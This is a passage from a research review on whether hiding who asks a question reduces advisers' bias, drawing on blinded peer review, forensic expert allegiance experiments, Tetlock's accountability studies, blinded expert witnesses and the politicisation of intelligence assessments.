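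Blinding can still be useful when many reviewers guess who wrote the paper. In the ecology trial, which covered about 3,700 papers, authors in wealthier countries received higher scores and more invitations to revise their papers when reviewers could see who they were. Authors in poorer countries did about equally well either way. Fox found this difference even though more than half of the reviewers of blinded papers had at least a partly correct idea of who the authors were. If the formula holds, the full effect of blinding would be about twice the one measured.

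It is less safe to assume that reviewers recognise authors at random. Justice and colleagues found that blinding failed for 47 per cent of authors known to the second reviewer but only 21 per cent of the others. Blank found that the authors reviewers identified tended to be better known, or to belong to networks that circulated their drafts widely. If reviewers favour well-known authors, these are the authors who benefit most when their names are visible.

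The table below uses invented figures for three equally common kinds of author. Favouritism is how many percentage points a visible name adds to a paper's chance of acceptance.

| Author | Favouritism with name visible | Reviewers who recognise the author | Favouritism removed by blinding | Favouritism left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 20 | 60% | 8 | 12 |
| Well known | 10 | 40% | 6 | 4 |
| Little known | 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.4 |

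Blinding removes 80 per cent of the little-known author's small advantage but only 40 per cent of the star's large one. It also does less good overall than the average recognition rate suggests. The average favouritism is 10.7 points and the average recognition rate is 40 per cent, so the simple formula predicts that blinding will remove 6.4 points. It actually removes 5.2. The general formula is:

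average bias removed = (1 − average g) × average bias − covariance of g and bias

The covariance, which measures how much recognition and favouritism rise together, is 1.2 points here. A researcher who measured a gain of 5.2 points and applied the simple correction would estimate the full bias at 8.7 points, which is still two points too low.

Hiding names made almost no difference to acceptance rates for authors at the top five institutions in Blank's trial. Their papers may not have needed the affiliation to be accepted, or reviewers may have guessed who wrote them. We can't tell which from acceptance rates alone.

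When some reviewers guess who wrote a paper, it is better to keep every paper in its randomly assigned group and measure the effect of blinding as it works in practice, including those correct guesses. Dropping the reviewers who guessed correctly would make the comparison unfair, because the remaining blinded papers would come disproportionately from obscure authors but would be compared with all the papers reviewed under visible names.

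Even an accurate count of correctly guessed names would miss some leakage, because a reviewer can favour a prestigious laboratory without knowing who in it wrote the paper. In a study of reviewers for a social-work journal, 5 per cent correctly guessed something about the author but not the name. Similarly, an adviser who works out only that an anonymous question comes from someone in the cabinet knows enough to defer. None of these studies measured how often advisers work out where a question comes from, so their values of g apply only to authors.

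### Identification by machine

Software could identify many authors well before current AI models. In 2003 Hill and Provost used only the citations in physics papers to name the right author 45 per cent of the time, or 85 per cent for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Twenty years later, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues trained a model on the text and references of more than two million papers. It picked the right author from over 2,000 candidates for three papers in four. Each candidate had at least a few dozen publications. The model did almost as well with only the first 512 words of a paper as with the full text.

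General-purpose language models can now sometimes identify a paper's author from its title and abstract, without special training. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models five possible authors from the same field, and the best model ranked the right one first 42 per cent of the time. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11 per cent, which is worse than the 20 per cent expected from chance, so chance is a fairer baseline for the models than the researchers' score. The models were about as good at identifying a paper's least published author as its most published one, but that comparison is between co-authors of the same papers, so it doesn't show that obscure teams are as easy to identify as famous ones. Without a list of candidates, the models' answers were too patchy to analyse. Gloire and Mitra tested only two models, both trained on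 data ending in 2023 and without web access, so the result is weak evidence of what a reviewer could do with a current model and a search engine. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent full internet access. It re-identified users of the Hacker News forum and people who had taken part in interviews with an AI system, with high precision, from pseudonymous profiles and conversations alone. Those people were closer to a hidden asker than any author in peer review is, though an interview contains many more clues than a single question.

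## Experts who know, or do not know, which side is asking

An expert witness is the closest human match to an adviser who may or may not know who is asking, because a lawyer usually chooses her, pays her and hopes for a particular answer.

### The same files for both sides

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution, and others that they were working for the defence.

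*Bias in the Court*, a Pacific Standard magazine report on the experiment, describes an elaborate deception. The researchers offered free training in two tests for assessing sex offenders to practitioners who would later score some files for $100 each. The training drew 118 people from 15 states, and all but ten returned three weeks later. Each person who returned then met a real lawyer for about 15 minutes.

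The lawyer's script depended on the side he claimed to represent. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that he told the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. He told the prosecution group that the offenders the prosecution took to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow if the consultation went well. Four participants saw through the story, and the researchers discarded their scores.

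The two tests differ in how much they rely on the expert's judgement. For the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which gives a score out of 40, the expert judges traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, a master's thesis (Short, 2024), gives the effect sizes for each test. The effect size d is the gap between the two sides' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a side. The last column converts it into a probability, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

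| Test | Effect size (d) | Chance that a random prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a random defence expert |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |
| No allegiance | 0 | 50% |

The PCL-R figures cover only the three of four files where the difference was statistically significant. The fourth offender scored very low for psychopathy, so defence experts had little room to give a lower score. On the Static-99R, RSOL Wisconsin reports a significant difference on one file, while Short calls the differences non-significant. On either account, the PCL-R, which relies more on the expert's judgement, was more open to allegiance effects.

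On the three main files, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than defence experts did. Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. On one file, prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie said that not every expert showed bias. The experiment can't show which experts did, because nobody scored the same file for both sides. The researchers looked for a trait that made experts more susceptible and found none. They also found that a few extreme partisans couldn't explain the effect.

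One widely reported figure makes the effect look larger than it was. In 29 per cent of all possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence's expert did. Pacific Standard quotes Boccaccini as saying that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent of pairings. But the 3 per cent benchmark reflects the test's usual margin of error, and experts on the same side differed from one another by much more than that.

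An average gap of three points and an effect size (d) of 0.7, the middle of the range, imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points within each side. If scores follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of pairings would then have a gap of more than six points in the expected direction, close to the 29 per cent in the experiment. Without any allegiance, ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in about 16 per cent of pairings, so allegiance probably doubled the number of large gaps.

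The experts were poor judges of their own vulnerability to bias. When the researchers asked who was most at risk, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

### What random assignment rules out

Before the experiment, Murrie and colleagues had compared PCL-R scores from 23 trials in Texas. Short reports that prosecution experts' scores were 1.03 standard deviations higher than defence experts' scores. But lawyers in real cases can pick experts who already favour their side. *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (Robertson, 2014) cites a study of doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth. Only 21 per cent came close to dividing their work evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

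Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Nine per cent would accept capital cases from the defence but not the prosecution, and they tended to oppose the death penalty strongly. None would accept them from the prosecution but not the defence. Sixty-eight per cent would accept them from either side or the court, and most of the rest would refuse all capital cases.

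Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish selection effects, in which lawyers pick friendly experts or experts pick the side they favor, from the allegiance that develops after an expert is hired. Their experiment ruled out selection effects by randomly assigning experts to sides. Everyone also read the same files, whereas opposing experts in real cases may interview different people. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the gap in scores must therefore have come from what happened after assignment.

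Selection may still matter, since both effects can operate in the same case. We can't subtract 0.85 from 1.03 to find how much selection adds, because experts in real cases may spend weeks with the lawyer who hired them, and their allegiance in court could be stronger than it was after a 15-minute meeting.

The experiment also didn't separate the reasons for allegiance. The experts learned which side had hired them, heard what it believed, and had some hope of more work from it. This is like answering the transport minister's question after seeing both her signature and her opinion, while she is paying. Hiding only her name might remove much of the effect or very little. Because every expert worked for one side or the other, the experiment can't show which side's experts moved away from a neutral opinion, or what a blinded expert would have said.

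### Adding a neutral client

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) included a neutral client, the court. The study involved 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how experts assess the credibility of witnesses. Each participant first received a letter and a note of a phone call from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The two lawyers argued for their own side, while the court set out both positions. All participants then read the same ambiguous summary of a child abuse case.

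On a scale of 0 to 100, experts hired by the defence rated the child's allegations at about 20 on average, those hired by the victim's lawyer at 27, and those hired by the court at 28. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the defence's experts chose more evidence against the child than the victim's experts did. That difference was small, and neither group differed reliably from the court's experts. Working for the defence may have shifted experts' ratings more than working for the victim's lawyer did, but the experiment is too small to establish this.

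Other results are just as mixed. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters, only one of which produced an allegiance effect. McAuliff and Arter gave 25 experts a transcript of a police interview with a child. Short reports that those assigned to the prosecution made a larger share of comments favouring that side (d = 0.84). The effect seems more likely when the evidence isn't blatantly flawed, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, though its headline states the opposite. This is apparently because even a partisan expert can find little to say in favour of badly flawed evidence.

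Instructions have done little to fix the problem. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used a structured method that intelligence analysts developed for weighing rival explanations, and it made no reliable difference. Asking people to consider evidence on both sides didn't help in the earlier work either. Short reminded participants of an expert's duty to be impartial and saw no improvement, although with 38 people she could easily have missed a moderate one. These failures are a reason to withhold the client's identity, but none of the experiments tried it.

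### Answering to someone whose views are unknown

People may conform even when they aren't paid. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarises an article by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of his starting assumptions is that people generally want the approval of those they answer to. Someone who has to justify an opinion can get that approval by agreeing with the listener, if she knows what the listener thinks. If she doesn't know, she has to prepare for objections from any direction.

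In 1983, Tetlock asked people for their views on affirmative action, capital punishment and defence spending. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose politics they didn't know, while others expected to stay anonymous. People who knew the listener's politics shifted their views towards the listener's, while those who expected a listener with unknown politics gave more complex answers, recognising more considerations and the tensions between them.

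A complex answer can still be a poor one, since someone can score well for complexity by listing the arguments for and against capital punishment without reaching a conclusion. Tasks with a right answer are more informative. In 1987 Tetlock and Kim showed people a stranger's replies to part of a personality test and asked them to predict the rest. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Those who learned this only after seeing the replies showed no such benefit. In another experiment, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that people who had already committed to an opinion responded to accountability by defending it.

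Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that only particular kinds of accountability encourage self-critical thought. Before people form an opinion, they have to learn that they will be held accountable for it, and they must not know the views of the audience they will answer to. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about the reasoning than the result and has a legitimate reason to ask.

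Hiding the asker's views therefore meets only one of several conditions, and it could undermine others. An adviser who receives an anonymous question may assume that nobody well informed will read the answer, or that nobody will challenge it. To get the benefit Tetlock found, the adviser has to expect a demanding reader whose opinion is unknown. An adviser who expects no reader is closer to the anonymous participants in the 1983 experiment, who had less reason to think hard.

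Even under good conditions, extra thought can lead to hedging. In 1989 Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from useful facts mixed with irrelevant ones. People who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to the irrelevant facts, which pulled their predictions towards the middle. They seem to have tried to use everything they were given. An unknown audience is therefore most helpful when the question contains relevant evidence and little else. When the question contains a lot of irrelevant detail, or a bland answer is the easiest to defend, the adviser may give a cautious, less accurate answer.

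Studies of auditors show the same two tendencies in ordinary work. Junior auditors prepare judgements that a partner in the firm will review. Wilks (2002) asked auditors to assess whether a company could stay in business, and told them the partner's view either before or after they evaluated the evidence. Those who heard it first read the evidence as more consistent with the partner's view. The partner's opinion had affected how they interpreted the evidence. Reluctance to contradict him can't explain the difference, because both groups eventually knew what he thought.

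Hoffman and Patton (1997) studied how auditors assess the risk of fraud. Irrelevant information weakened their assessments. Accountability had made this effect worse for Tetlock and Boettger's participants, but it didn't for the auditors. Instead, it made them more conservative, so they rated the risk higher. Missing a fraud is usually more embarrassing for an auditor than raising a false alarm, so auditors who don't know their reader may lean toward caution in every answer.

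*Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that their main constituencies would find acceptable over more accurate information. The participants had colleagues and clients in mind but were not told what any of them thought, so they may have aimed at presumed opinions, as an adviser can when a boss does not state her view.

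### How a lawyer hires a blinded expert

Robertson's "blind expertise" is meant to prevent both selection effects and allegiance. Robertson and the Civil Jury Project, which promotes the method, describe the following procedure:

1. A lawyer for either side asks an intermediary for an opinion. She doesn't have to tell the court or her opponent. She specifies the expert's specialty and training, supplies a file of the facts and pays in advance.
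2. The intermediary finds a qualified expert who is willing to testify for either side. It could do this by choosing at random from a list of experts it has already screened.
3. The expert receives the file without the client's name, confirms that she has the information she needs and writes a report.
4. The intermediary sends the report to the lawyer, who decides whether to use it.
5. If the lawyer uses it, she can then meet the expert and prepare her for questioning. The expert's main opinion is already in writing. The intermediary provides a sworn statement of how it selected her.
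6. If the report is unfavourable, the lawyer can keep it private and hire a conventional expert, or settle the case.

The intermediary also has to resist pressure from its clients. The Civil Jury Project suggests that the staff who select experts should have no contact with the lawyers, and that the intermediary should serve both plaintiffs and defendants.

The file is a possible weakness, because the lawyer supplies it. If she leaves out an awkward scan or opens with her client's version of events, the expert may guess the side and will have a slanted view of the facts. Murrie's experts all received the same files, so the experiment did not measure this danger. The expert can ask for missing information only if she realises that it is missing. An opponent could expose the omission in court, but a minister who asks for advice in private has no opponent to do so.

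*Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, objects that the scheme would take the choice of expert away from the parties. That misdescribes the scheme, because each side decides whether to use a blinded expert. The post's better point is that some experts read studies more critically than others. A lawyer who knows the field may find a better expert than one drawn at random from a list, and a client who chooses blinding gives up the benefit of that knowledge.

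### Whether jurors trust a blinded expert

A self-interested client will pay for blinding only if it helps win cases. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. Each juror saw a randomly assigned version in which the patient's expert, the doctor's expert, or neither was blinded. Some also heard the judge explain what blinding meant.

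When neither expert was blinded, 46 per cent of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for the side that called her. Starting from 46 per cent, about 63 per cent of jurors would find negligence when the patient's expert was blinded, and about 30 per cent when the doctor's was. Blinding also moved the average award by more than $100,000. Robertson and Yokum conclude that blinding could benefit a client even if the judge never explains it.

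The experiment measured persuasion, however. Because the care in the staged case was negligent, blinded experts moved jurors towards the right verdict when they testified for the patient and away from it when they testified for the doctor. Jurors' trust in blinding improves verdicts only if blinded experts are right more often than conventional ones, which the experiment didn't test.

### Burying an unwelcome opinion

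One objection to blinding experts is that a client could keep buying opinions until one was favourable, then show the jury only that one. Suppose blinded experts are right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A client in the wrong has a 20 per cent chance of a favourable opinion on the first try, but a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one in three tries. For a client in the right, the figures are 80 and 99 per cent. After one try, the client in the right is four times as likely to have a favourable opinion to show. After three, if the client hides the unfavourable ones, the ratio falls to about two, so a favourable opinion is much weaker evidence.

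Under Robertson's conditional disclosure rule, a client who uses a blinded opinion at trial must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question. If a client received an unfavorable opinion and then used a favorable second one, the jury would therefore get one opinion on each side. Robertson argues that most clients would do better to hide the first opinion and hire a conventional expert. The Civil Jury Project's stricter version doesn't allow a client to return to the blinded pool.

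The legal scholar Jonah Gelbach replied that a second try may sometimes be worthwhile. If experts often clear careless doctors by mistake but almost never blame careful ones, and the jury knows this, a patient whose first expert clears the doctor might try again, because one opinion blaming him would outweigh one clearing him. Robertson accepts the logic but thinks such cases are extremely rare, since courts seldom know an expert's error rates that precisely. Both agree that the jury wouldn't be misled, because it would see all the blinded opinions.

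The rule still allows a client to withhold a single unwelcome opinion. The harm this does depends on whether the other side also consults a blinded expert. If both sides consult one, with the same 80 per cent accuracy, there is a 64 per cent chance that only the deserving side will have a favourable opinion and a 4 per cent chance that only the undeserving side will. In the remaining 32 per cent of cases, both sides have a favourable opinion or neither does. When just one side presents a blinded expert, that side is in the right about 94 per cent of the time, even though its opponent has withheld an opinion. The figure would be lower if difficult cases tended to mislead both experts.

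This check disappears if only one side uses the procedure, and it is also missing outside the courtroom. A leader who asks privately and dislikes the answer can ignore it or ask again without anyone else finding out. Blinding may give her an honest answer, but it can't make her use that answer or show it to others.

### Case managers in forensic laboratories

A police laboratory can't easily hide from its examiners who is asking, because nearly all its requests come from the police. But it can hide what the detectives hope to hear by putting Thompson's case manager between them and the examiner. The case manager knows the whole file, helps the detectives decide which tests to run, and keeps irrelevant facts, such as a suspect's confession, from the examiner.

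Some facts are useful at one stage and harmful at another, so a laboratory can release them in stages. Krane and colleagues proposed this for DNA in 2008 and called it "sequential unmasking". An analyst who has a mixture of several people's DNA first records which genetic markers she can see and which signals are too faint to trust. She then receives the suspect's profile and compares it with the mixture. If she had the profile from the start, she might accept a faint signal because it matched him and dismiss another because it didn't.

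The evidence that context can mislead examiners is fairly strong. Robertson notes that a fingerprint examiner may reach different conclusions about the same prints when the background information changes. In the best-known demonstration, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five examiners pairs of prints that each had called a match several years earlier, but told them the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification by the FBI. Four of the five changed their conclusion.

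Dror and Hampikian (2011) took a DNA mixture from a real rape case, in which analysts who knew the background had concluded that they couldn't exclude a suspect. They gave the same data to 17 analysts without the background, and only one agreed. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, so hiding the background didn't remove all the subjectivity. The background may not explain the whole difference between the original analysts and the 17, because the two groups may also have differed in training and standards. The fingerprint study avoids this problem by comparing examiners with themselves, but it had only five participants and used an unusually strong suggestion.

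Neither study tested a case manager. To do that, a laboratory could prepare samples of known origin, give some examiners the whole file and others the case manager's extract, and compare their errors. An intermediary makes such checks easier. The Houston Forensic Science Center separates its analysts from the people who submit evidence, so its staff can slip mock cases into the ordinary workload and measure how well analysts perform when they don't know they are being tested.

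There is less evidence on the drawbacks of using case managers. They need enough expertise to know which facts matter, and each handover takes time. In a small laboratory, two examiners could manage each other's cases, which avoids hiring anyone but takes time away from testing. A case manager may also withhold something the examiner needs, such as that a document had been wet. Staged release makes this mistake less serious, because the examiner sees the missing fact later and can revise her opinion.

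It also leaves a record of what the examiner thought before and after learning the context. Suppose an adviser forecasts that a congestion charge will cut traffic by 6 per cent, then learns that the minister expects 14 and raises the forecast to 9. The minister can see that three points of the new figure came from her own opinion, and can ask what justifies them. She would see only the 6 under full blinding and only the 9 under none. The drawback is that people who have committed themselves to a position tend to defend it, as Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found, so the adviser may cling to the first forecast even when the minister's information is good.

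## Intelligence analysis and staff briefings

Intelligence analysts answer questions from presidents and generals, who often have a public stake in the answer. The evidence on how analysts cope with this comes from histories, personal testimony and staff surveys, and includes no randomised experiment like Murrie's on expert witnesses. So it can suggest how pressure reaches an adviser, but it can't measure how much any one safeguard helps.

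### Whether agencies hide the asker

This record doesn't establish that any intelligence agency has routinely hidden from its analysts which official asked a question. Most of the published advice favours closer contact between analysts and officials. The CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an anthology drawn mainly from the agency's own journal and covering about fifty years, summarises more than twenty articles. Many of them are about bringing the two groups closer, and no summary mentions hiding an official's name. This is only weak evidence that no agency does so, because the anthology leaves out classified work and has little on how managers assign questions.

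Agencies have formal systems for handling requests for information, which they use to route questions, set priorities and avoid duplicate work. Knowing who made the request helps with all three. A military request typically states who wants the answer, why, and when it would no longer be useful. A manager could remove the name before giving the question to an analyst, but that would be a local practice rather than part of the formal system.

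An unattributed memorandum hides the adviser's identity but not the asker's, so the author may still know exactly what the asker wanted. In July 2026 the White House released intelligence files to support President Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026), by a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, reports that the files included a three-page CIA note with no date, authoring office or description of its sources. Leaving a note unsigned may protect its author, but readers can't tell how much weight it deserves.

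The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 1950s, keeps experts anonymous to one another. In an early test that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. They answered five rounds of questionnaires separately, and the organisers passed information between them without saying who had supplied it. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at the start and from 167 to 360 at the end.

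The experts came closer to agreement, but nobody knew the right number, so the test can't show that they became more accurate. They also knew they were answering RAND's questions. Delphi hides panel members from one another, which can stop a junior member from deferring to a famous one but won't correct a whole panel's lean towards what the sponsor hopes to hear.

### Kent, Kendall and the right distance

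American intelligence officers have argued more about how closely analysts and officials should work together than about hiding officials from analysts. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, set out the problem in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* describes the book and the argument that followed.

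Kent wanted analysts to work in an institution separate from the officials they served. He had resigned from the State Department in 1946 after it scattered his research staff among its policy bureaus. He thought good managers could prevent some problems of working for a policy boss, such as a stream of trivial questions. But he saw no way to prevent analysts' tendency to skew their work to fit the boss's wishes and fears.

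Yet Kent also wrote that intelligence "cannot serve if it does not know the doer's mind", the doer being the official who will act on it. He considered too much distance a greater danger than too little, because intelligence that officials ignore is useless. His compromise was to keep the two organisations separate and use every available means to make each familiar with the other.

Kent tried to make analysts less dependent on an official's approval while still letting them know the official's opinion. Blinding instead hides the opinion without reducing that dependence.

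Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch, thought that even this left analysts too detached. In a 1949 review of the book, he complained that Kent treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which analysts had only to read out. Kendall wanted analysts to help elected leaders change events. In his view, an analyst should identify what would decide whether Charles de Gaulle took power in France, and how outsiders could influence the outcome, rather than predict that he would do so within six months. Kendall also wanted analysts to consider alternative American policies, which the agencies treated as a domestic matter and avoided.

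Kendall's kind of question is harder to make anonymous, because advice on how to influence de Gaulle, like advice on the congestion charge, depends on what the asker has the power to do. The chance that de Gaulle takes power by a given date is the same whoever wants to know.

Davis doubts that Kent and Kendall had much of a debate at the time, and thinks Kendall's views were far from the mainstream. But later reviews found problems with the distance between analysts and officials. Kerbel and Olcott, in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, collect complaints from four of them, from 1966 to 1996. The first, by the CIA's inspector general, found that nobody had defined what the government needed from intelligence, so the agencies collected nearly everything just in case. Ten years later, a Senate committee found that senior officials rarely explained to analysts how a report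 could have been more useful. These complaints concern usefulness and waste, so they don't show whether analysts who work closely with officials are right more often.

Kerbel and Olcott also recount a conversation between Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, and Thomas Fingar, an intelligence officer in her department. After he briefed her on a Middle Eastern country, she asked what she should do. Fingar first replied that analysts don't make policy, then that he didn't know enough about her objectives to give an informed answer. When she pressed him, he suggested a course of action.

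Knowing the asker's purpose can also help an analyst decide which possibilities to examine. Davis explains in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that an analyst who calls something unlikely usually means the odds are about three to one against it, and then moves on. An official with a policy to advance may think a one-in-four chance is well worth pursuing. The official can accept the analyst's estimate but still need more detail about the unlikely case, which an analyst who doesn't know the purpose may leave out.

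In the same paper, Davis suggests that analysts play the part of a critical official when they review their drafts, to find weak points in advance. But Tetlock found that people who didn't know their listener's views thought more carefully, and an analyst who can imitate a particular official well knows what would please her.

But analysts who work close to policymakers don't always agree with them. Miller (2018), in *Intelligence and Policy*, argues for "thin walls" between the two groups, drawing on 25 years in the State Department's intelligence bureau, whose analysts share a building with diplomats and attend many of their meetings. Miller says the bureau was one of two that added dissenting footnotes to the official estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002. One case can't show that working close to policymakers made the dissent more likely. Miller also says analysts need the backing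 of their superiors to resist pressure, and this may matter more than how close they are to policymakers.

Kent came to think that the right distance between analysts and officials depended on the question. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) draws on notes for lectures he gave in the early 1970s. Kent thought warnings fail because analysts and officials are too far apart. Analysts dread missing a disaster, so they warn too often. Officials know this, and taking a warning seriously means disrupting the work of perhaps a hundred people.

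Kent thought analysts and officials could be too close when judging an enemy's intentions. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles turned up, Kent asked four leading government experts on the Soviet Union what they had believed, and all four said they had accepted the estimate. Hiding who wanted the estimate would probably not have corrected this mistake, because analysts and officials were relying on the same history of Soviet caution and did not need flattery to agree.

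CIA analysts in the 1960s and 1970s mostly followed the cautious side of Kent's advice. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis from 1982 to 1986, tried to bring analysts closer to officials again and wanted them to spell out what every assessment meant for American policy. Davis, who was teaching a course for CIA analysts at the time, recalls that his students regularly invoked Kent's name to oppose the change.

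### When leaders want agreement

Leaders can ignore intelligence estimates they dislike, yet some try to change them. In the doctoral thesis *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) argues that these leaders have committed themselves to a controversial policy and need support at home. Intelligence agencies have access to secrets, so their public agreement is unusually persuasive. Rovner defines politicisation as the attempt to manipulate intelligence to reflect policy preferences.

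Rovner tests this idea on pairs of cases. The Johnson administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicised it. The Nixon and Ford administrations both politicised estimates of Soviet nuclear forces, despite their differences. The last pair is Britain and the United States before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Rovner concludes that domestic politics explains these cases better than the personalities or organisations involved. The cases are too few to show how often leaders apply such pressure, but they give some idea of when to expect it.

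If Rovner is right, a leader in this position wants an endorsement as well as information. An anonymous question would not secure an endorsement, because the analysts have to know what they are endorsing. So leaders would be least willing to hide their views when hiding them would help most.

Rovner distinguishes direct politicisation, in which a leader intervenes to change a particular conclusion, from indirect politicisation, in which the leader signals the desired answer. As an example of the direct kind, Curlee cites General William Westmoreland, who in 1967 reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over a CIA analyst's objections. Officials can signal indirectly through which questions they ask and how often they ask them. Removing the asker's name leaves these signals in place. If a transport minister sends the same anonymous question about her congestion charge three times, the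 adviser can guess that someone disliked the first two answers.

Officials can have legitimate reasons for asking an analyst again. In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Davis argues that they are entitled to question an analyst's assumptions, ask for a closer look at the evidence and change the question. Analysts who call all of this politicisation may dismiss good criticism. The problem begins when the answer changes without grounds in the evidence or reasoning.

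Some analysts censor themselves without being told to. The Intercept describes a RAND study, based on interviews with nearly a dozen current and former officials, which found that agencies tend to introduce bias through self-censorship. A former military analyst quoted in the study said his colleagues left some issues out of regular updates because the findings might displease their superiors. The interviews are too few to show how common this is, but blinding would do little to prevent it, because analysts write regular updates for readers they already know, without waiting for a question.

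### The Central Command survey

The best-known figures on pressure on analysts come from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In May 2015, an analyst there complained that senior intelligence officers were altering assessments to make the campaign against Islamic State look more successful. The House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016) investigated and published results from an annual government survey of analysts conducted from August to October 2015.

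Ali (2016), in the Reuters report *U.S. Mideast intelligence analysts fear superiors distorting findings*, writes that 40 per cent of the 125 CENTCOM analysts and managers surveyed reported an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year, compared with an average of 13 per cent elsewhere. More than half of CENTCOM analysts said that the command's procedures and structure hampered objective analysis. Only 36 per cent of CENTCOM respondents were confident that their managers weren't deliberately distorting or suppressing analysis, compared with 72 per cent at the other eight commands.

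The survey was voluntary, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, the true share reporting distortion at CENTCOM would be 25 per cent instead of 40. Grievances could have inflated the average elsewhere too, so they don't easily explain why CENTCOM's figure was three times as high. But the survey measured what people believed their superiors were doing, and some may have mistaken ordinary editing for distortion.

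The task force also compared the intelligence reports themselves and found that selected weekly and monthly reports for CENTCOM's senior leaders were generally more positive than similar reports that its commander was unlikely to see. This is the closest comparison in this record between an answer for a powerful reader and an answer for somebody else. It is a loose comparison because the reports had different authors and the Defense Department supplied only some of those that the task force requested.

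Analysts told the task force that their superiors often overrode intelligence with reports from military units in the field. The superiors replied that these units knew things the analysts didn't. No one interviewed could recall a field report making an assessment gloomier, and the final assessments were typically more optimistic than events warranted.

The investigation had its own limits. The task force interviewed only five analysts in full, four others declined, and Defense Department officials sat in on the interviews. Three Republicans led it, with no Democrats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Intelligence Questions*. The Pentagon's inspector general later reached a milder conclusion. According to The Washington Times (2017), his report found no "systematic or intentional distortion" and no misconduct, though he was troubled that half of the analysts surveyed believed otherwise.

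Both investigations could be right, since an editor who sincerely trusts optimistic field reports can tilt an assessment without meaning to. Either way, according to the task force, senior editors made the changes after the analysts had done their work. Hiding the commander's identity from the analysts would not have prevented this, because the editors knew who would read the result.

### The Venezuela assessment

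In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The council writes joint assessments for American intelligence agencies. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, writes that the question came from Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, and that she passed it to the intelligence council. She doesn't say whether she told the analysts that the question came from Miller.

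Leaving out his name might have made little difference. According to Curlee, the question's wording nearly matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law. Anyone who recognised the law could guess why the White House was asking and which answer it would welcome. A more neutral question, such as how the government and the gang were connected, would have revealed less, but the analysts might then not have addressed the point on which the law depended.

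The council concluded that the gang had not entered the country at the direction of Venezuela's president, which undercut the administration's case in court. Curlee writes that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the conclusion. The acting chair refused, and Gabbard removed him.

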